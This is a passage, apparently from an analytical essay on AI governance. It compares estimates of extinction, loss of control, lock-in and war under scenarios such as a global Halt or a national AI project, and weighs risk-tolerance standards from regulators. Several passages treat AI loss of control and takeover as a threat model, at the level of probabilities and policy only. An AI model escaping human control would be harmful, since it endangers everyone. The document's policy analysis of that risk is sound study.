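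In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries stayed the same, and at 25 percent if the world united under one government. Caplan admitted that these are guesses, but they show that the lock-in rating of a Halt depends on how close its inspectors and chip controls come to a world government.

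LEAP's experts also see roughly a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. This is a milder danger than lock-in, because countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before. The forecast is therefore evidence only about the first step towards lock-in.

### Putting the figures on one scale

These estimates refer to different periods, so a reader has to convert them before comparing them. If *P* is the chance of something happening over *n* years and the yearly risk is constant, that yearly risk is

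1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

| Estimate | As stated | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction from AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI experts in the same tournament: extinction from AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment | 5% within 100 years | 0.05% |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment | 5%, no date | cannot be converted |
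| LEAP experts, 2026: AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026: extinction or disempowerment | 25% before 2100 | 0.4% |
| Hellman: world war from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.02–0.5% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005: any nuclear attack | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
| A great-power rivalry, Allison's count, if it lasts 40 years | 75% per rivalry | 3.4% |

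Hellman's upper figure of 0.5 percent a year adds up to 39 percent over a century, which is higher than the safety leaders' 25 percent. The estimates also cover events as different as a world war, a single nuclear attack and human extinction, so ranking policies by these yearly figures without weighing the harms gives meaningless results.

The constant rate is a simplification, because most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to be concentrated around its arrival. If the safety leaders' entire 25 percent risk fell within 15 years, the annual risk would be 1.9 percent during those years and zero afterwards.

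Statements from individuals are harder still to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. As constant annual risks, Hubinger's figure is at least 1 percent and Williams's is about 33 percent. Williams's figure estimates the risk under Light-Touch but doesn't estimate how likely that path is to continue.

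Supporters of a Halt have grouped together figures that measure different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, a 20 percent estimate by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the finding that 38 percent of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Amodei was talking about something going badly wrong for civilisation, which could fall far short of extinction, and the researchers were assuming that human-level AI gets built. The citations support the claim that many informed people are worried, but together they don't provide an estimate of the risk.

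### What the verdicts assume

A verdict such as "the National Project is worse than the Halt" is true only for certain combinations of probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the four harms are equally bad and independent of each other, so that a scenario's total risk is one minus the chance of avoiding all four. Suppose also that once a Halt is achieved, loss of control, misuse and war each have a 2 percent chance of happening. The two numbers then in dispute are the chance that the National Project loses control of its AI and the chance that the Halt ends in lock-in.

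The table shows how high the Halt's lock-in risk can go before the verdict becomes false for two readers. The first gives the National Project a 10 percent risk of war and a 10 percent risk of lock-in. The second gives it a 1 percent risk of war and a 2 percent risk of lock-in. Both give it a 2 percent risk of misuse.

| Chance that the project loses control | Limit if the project's other risks are large | Limit if they are small |
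|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16% | verdict always false |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 24% | 9% |
| 25% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 58% | 49% |

A person who shares the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction risk can therefore still agree with the verdict if they fear that the project would start a war or a dictatorship. Without that fear, they would reject the verdict however effective they thought the Halt's inspectors would be. Someone whose estimate of extinction risk is near the surveyed researchers' 5 percent, and who has little fear of war, would accept the verdict only if the Halt had less than a 4 percent chance of ending in lock-in.

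The words High, Mid and Low in Barnett and Scher's table need the same treatment, because people attach very different numbers to such words. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, signed a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

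If all four harms are again equally bad, Barnett and Scher's ratings become probabilities, and these are the total risks under three possible meanings:

| Low, Mid and High mean | Halt | Threat of Sabotage | Light-Touch | National Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1% and 5% | 1% | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| 1%, 5% and 25% | 8% | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| 5%, 15% and 50% | 27% | 66% | 82% | 88% |

The Halt is the best option on every reading, since it dominates the other three. The order of the last two columns is less certain. If Mid meant 20 percent, with Low at 1 and High at 25, Light-Touch would have a total risk of 64 percent and the National Project 58. Barnett and Scher find the Halt's risk acceptable and the others' unacceptable, so their threshold for acceptable risk must lie between the totals in the first two columns. It could be 5 percent on the mildest reading or 50 percent on the harshest.

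They call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so High in that column should mean more than 50 percent, at least if the project gets as far as building it. High can hardly mean that for war. Even if it meant only 25 percent there, a ten-year National Project would need a yearly risk of 2.8 percent, nearly six times Hellman's upper figure for a crisis like Cuba. A government racing for permanent dominance might be that dangerous. Allison's count of rivalries would support that view, though the Cold War ended peacefully.

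Low is the hardest of the three ratings to justify. Suppose Low means a risk of at most 5 percent, High means 50 percent, and a Halt that breaks down returns the world to a race with a High risk of losing control. Then even if an orderly end to the Halt carries no risk, the Halt can be rated Low only if its total chance of breaking down is at most 10 percent. For a 20-year Halt, that is about 0.5 percent a year. The arms control treaties failed at a rate of 1.8 to 6.6 percent a year.

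## When is a risk unacceptable?

Barnett and Scher conclude that every scenario except a Halt carries an "unacceptable" risk. That conclusion depends on a standard for acceptable risk as well as on probabilities. People use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that a risk is above a fixed limit, that a safer option is available, or that somebody is imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

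The same plan can pass one of these tests and fail another. In these invented examples, the fixed limit is a 1 percent total risk of catastrophe.

| Plan | Under the limit? | No safer option? | Agreed by those at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A National Project with a 5% risk, when every other option carries at least 8% | no | yes | no, because most of them live in other countries |
| A Halt with a 3% risk that nearly every government supports after a public debate, when nothing else is safer | no | yes | mostly |
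| A company's launch with a 0.5% risk, when one more year of safety research would cut it to 0.1% | yes | no | no |

What Barnett and Scher need to show depends on what they mean by "unacceptable." If they mean that a Halt is safer than the other scenarios, the word only repeats their ranking, and it applies only if governments can achieve a Halt. If they mean that the risks are above a limit, they need to name the limit and show that a Halt is below it. If they object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without consent, the objection holds even for quite small risks. But a Halt would also harm people who didn't agree to it, such as patients whom a superintelligence might have cured.

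Regulators in other fields have faced the same ambiguity for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three kinds of standard. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which usually becomes a limit that no benefit can override. The second weighs the benefits of a precaution against its cost. The third requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances. HSE combines all three because it thinks each works badly if applied everywhere. Fixed limits can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases, cost comparisons put no ceiling on risk, and always requiring the best technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

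### Limits in other industries

HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Barring exceptional reasons, no benefit justifies exceeding these limits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that a company must keep adding precautions until the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles.

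HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political decision about the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

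The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents. Cancer deaths caused by a plant should likewise be at most 0.1 percent of nearby cancer deaths from other causes. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year when the commission adopted the goals in the 1980s, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals are not a regulation, but they have influenced how the commission decides whether to require improvements at existing plants.

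Aviation's best-known limit is that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed to reduce this to one per 10 million. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided that target by 100. The limit therefore depends on a round-number guess about how many dangerous failures there are and on past accident records, which don't exist for superintelligence.

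Globaia's *How It Could Go* gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a single existing dam and compares forecasts of extinction with it. The 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 average about 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,500 for the AI experts. Because extinction would kill everyone, these are also each person's risk of dying that way. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the superforecasters' figure is tolerable and the experts' is four times the limit. But if the superforecasters' whole risk of 0.38 percent fell within ten years, it would average about 1 in 2,600 a year over that decade, which is above the limit.

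Even a tolerable risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point in a population of 8 billion prevents an expected 80 million deaths, worth £80 trillion on that valuation, or close to a year's output of the world economy. If the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, removing a tenth of it would be worth about £3 trillion. People who think extinction from AI is very unlikely could therefore still support very expensive precautions.

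The limits for large accidents would be far stricter. Tightening HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion to the number of people killed would give a limit for extinction of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch nuclear regulator tightens its limit with the square of the number of deaths, which would give about 1 in 60 sextillion (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). Humanity could never meet either limit, since asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every 100 million years. These calculations apply the rules far beyond their purpose, and HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to large industrial installations.

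Borrowing a limit from another industry would not settle when a risk is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on the annual probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

### Limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, and are useful mainly for identifying models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Risk thresholds depend on the probability and severity of harm, which are what people care about but are also the hardest to measure.

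Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. A company works out how a given ability could lead to harm, and what level of that ability would make the risk too high without further protection. It then bases most decisions on tests of that ability. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

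How strict a risk limit is depends on what it covers as well as on the number. For rocket launches, American regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. AI would need similar adjustments, because a limit that looks strict for each release could allow a high risk overall. If regulators allowed a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe per release, and six companies each released four models a year, the total would be about 0.24 percent a year and 2.4 percent over a decade.

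*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter view. It calls intolerable risks "absolute" and sees no benefit that could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. It recommends setting thresholds well short of the danger, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. For models that anyone can download, which a developer can't recall, it suggests a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the threshold when it is substantially more useful than existing sources such as the internet and scientific literature.

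Raman and colleagues' list of intolerable risks includes discrimination and toxic content, so "intolerable" doesn't always mean catastrophic. Crossing some of their thresholds would lead only to more safeguards, not to a stop. Raman and colleagues also leave important numbers blank, as in their example of AI that speeds up AI research by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%". Somebody still has to choose y and z, and the disagreement is mostly about that choice.

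Company frameworks don't settle when a risk is unacceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The main frameworks since then have based their thresholds on what AI models can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

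Koessler and colleagues warn against justifying a risk by saying that competitors will take it anyway, because every company could use that argument to behave recklessly. Raman and colleagues make a similar point about comparing a new model with existing ones. If each model is allowed to be a little more dangerous than the last, the total danger can rise without limit while every step looks acceptable.

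Laws leave most of the decision to companies too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties. The act's code of practice asks developers to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their thresholds. HSE's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency. Neither the Californian nor the European rules set a probability above which a company must stop.

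Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because companies gain from taking the risk while other people bear much of it. Companies also have a reason to produce low risk estimates, so regulators would have to check them, perhaps by making their own. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51 and 78 percent of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

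### When every option is over the limit

A fixed limit on risk works well for a chemical plant because regulators can close the plant and leave its neighbours safer. But governments that reject one way of managing AI have to accept another, and every alternative might also exceed the limit.

The middle reading of Barnett and Scher's ratings gives a total risk of 8 percent for the Halt, 33 for Threat of Sabotage, 49 for Light-Touch and 58 for the National Project. A limit of 10 percent would rule out everything except the Halt. A limit of 40 percent would allow both the Halt and Threat of Sabotage but would not distinguish between them. A limit of 1 percent would rule out all four, whether the risk was 8 percent or 58 percent. A government that then refused to choose would get the default, which at present is close to Light-Touch, the second most dangerous option on these numbers.

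When every option fails, the sensible question is which risk to take. HSE already examines whether reducing one risk increases another. Its examples include a ban on one solvent that leads companies to use a more dangerous one, and a fan that clears the air in a workshop by blowing the fumes into the neighbourhood. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed this idea in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They call the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger it increases the countervailing risk. They classify the trade-offs by whether the new harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

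| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Offset: a Halt prevents one dangerous launch, then collapses into a faster race that leads to another | Transfer: a National Project protects Americans from foreign domination by exposing other countries to it |
| **Different kind of harm** | Substitution: inspectors reduce the risk of extinction but could help a tyrant | Transformation: a delay protects young people from a dangerous launch but leaves more old people to die of disease |

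The AI examples in the table are not Graham and Wiener's. Critics of a policy often treat countervailing risks like these as a reason to reject it, when the decision should depend on how large the risks are. Suppose a Halt would cut the chance of losing control from 30 to 8 percent and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 6 points. It would still be an improvement unless tyranny were more than 3.7 times as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks it is should oppose the Halt.

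Trade-offs between different people are harder to settle because one group gains from another's loss. Graham and Wiener recommend looking for measures that reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk. For a Halt, inspections might do this by confirming how much computing power a data centre is using for training without revealing its customers' data. They would make cheating harder and give a would-be dictator less information to exploit.

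### Russian roulette or surgery?

People who argue for a moratorium often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this comparison, and Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than the game. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has about a 17 percent chance of dying. Hardly anyone would play for money, and forcing other people to play would be far worse. If the risk from superintelligence is anywhere near 17 percent, the companies building it are forcing a similar risk on everyone.

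In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is unlike Russian roulette, which anyone can safely refuse to play. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who could live for several more months without an operation but is in increasing danger. Surgery might kill the patient immediately or bring many more years of good health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly. This comparison supports his finding that launching immediately, rather than never, could increase existing people's life expectancy even if the risk of everyone dying were almost 97 percent.

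The comparison with a heart patient is accurate for individuals, since everyone alive will die without some great medical advance, but not for humanity, which has survived the death of every earlier generation and could go on for a very long time. Humanity's chance of extinction from causes other than AI is probably far smaller than a heart patient's chance of dying, so humanity is more like a healthy person whose doctor proposes a dangerous operation that would also prevent some future illnesses. Which analogy fits therefore depends on whether only people alive today matter or whether human survival matters too.

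The analogy to heart surgery is also weaker for the young. About half of the people alive today are in their early thirties or younger, and most of them are not seriously ill. A failed heart operation leaves the patient's children and friends alive, but a failed launch might kill them too.

#### Could a better operation come later?

The patient in Bostrom's analogy considers whether a more skilful surgeon will become available, and Bostrom's models calculate how long to wait for one. But the models probably overstate the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, they assume that 2.5 percent die every year, or about 200 million people. The actual figure, based on the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a delay of a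 few years than the models assume.

Suppose the risk from a launch is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves an expected 160 million lives, while at most 62 million people who might have been saved die. If we use actual death rates in Bostrom's formula and let them rise as today's population ages, the best wait is about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 7 percent. This calculation doesn't count future generations, and it doesn't change the 97 percent figure, which compares launching now with never launching.

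Delaying superintelligence to make it safer brings its benefits only if development later resumes. Bostrom thinks how likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but today's leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that had made superintelligence taboo. He thinks a strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue. He is more positive about a limited deal in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

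Supporters of a Halt can reply that even if a permanent ban were a mistake, later governments could lift it, whereas nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. This is a strong reason to wait, though not for people who would die before the ban was lifted. It is also weaker if the Halt's enforcers could stop later governments from lifting the ban.

#### Who can accept the risk for everyone?

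A dying patient may choose to take a high-risk experimental drug, but may not give it to everyone else in the ward. Launching a superintelligent AI would expose eight billion people to the risk, and they want different things. In Bostrom's model, old people should want a launch much sooner than young people should, so any date overrides some people's preferences.

A Halt also overrides people who would accept the risk of a launch. Requiring everyone's agreement would therefore block both a launch and a Halt, which would again leave the default in place. But a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades, whereas people who die of cancer during a Halt die of a disease that nobody gave them. Most legal systems treat killing as much worse than failing to rescue. Someone who cares only about outcomes would reject this distinction and go back to comparing expected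 deaths.

Governments routinely accept risks on their citizens' behalf, as British ministers did for Canvey Island. A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s concluded that public opinion should underlie how risk is evaluated, according to HSE's 1992 paper on the tolerability of nuclear risks. But those plants mainly endangered people who could vote for the ministers responsible. If an American president approved a launch, it would also expose people in Kenya and Indonesia to the risk, and they cannot vote in American elections. Raman and colleagues point out that countries differ in how much risk they will accept, and that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic elsewhere.

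A treaty that most governments had debated and signed would come closer to consent than a decision by one president or a company's board, whether the governments agreed to launch or to stop. It would still be imperfect, since some of the governments would be dictatorships, and children and future generations would have no say. The consent argument for a Halt is therefore strongest if the Halt is temporary, because people who are now too young to vote could then help decide whether to launch.
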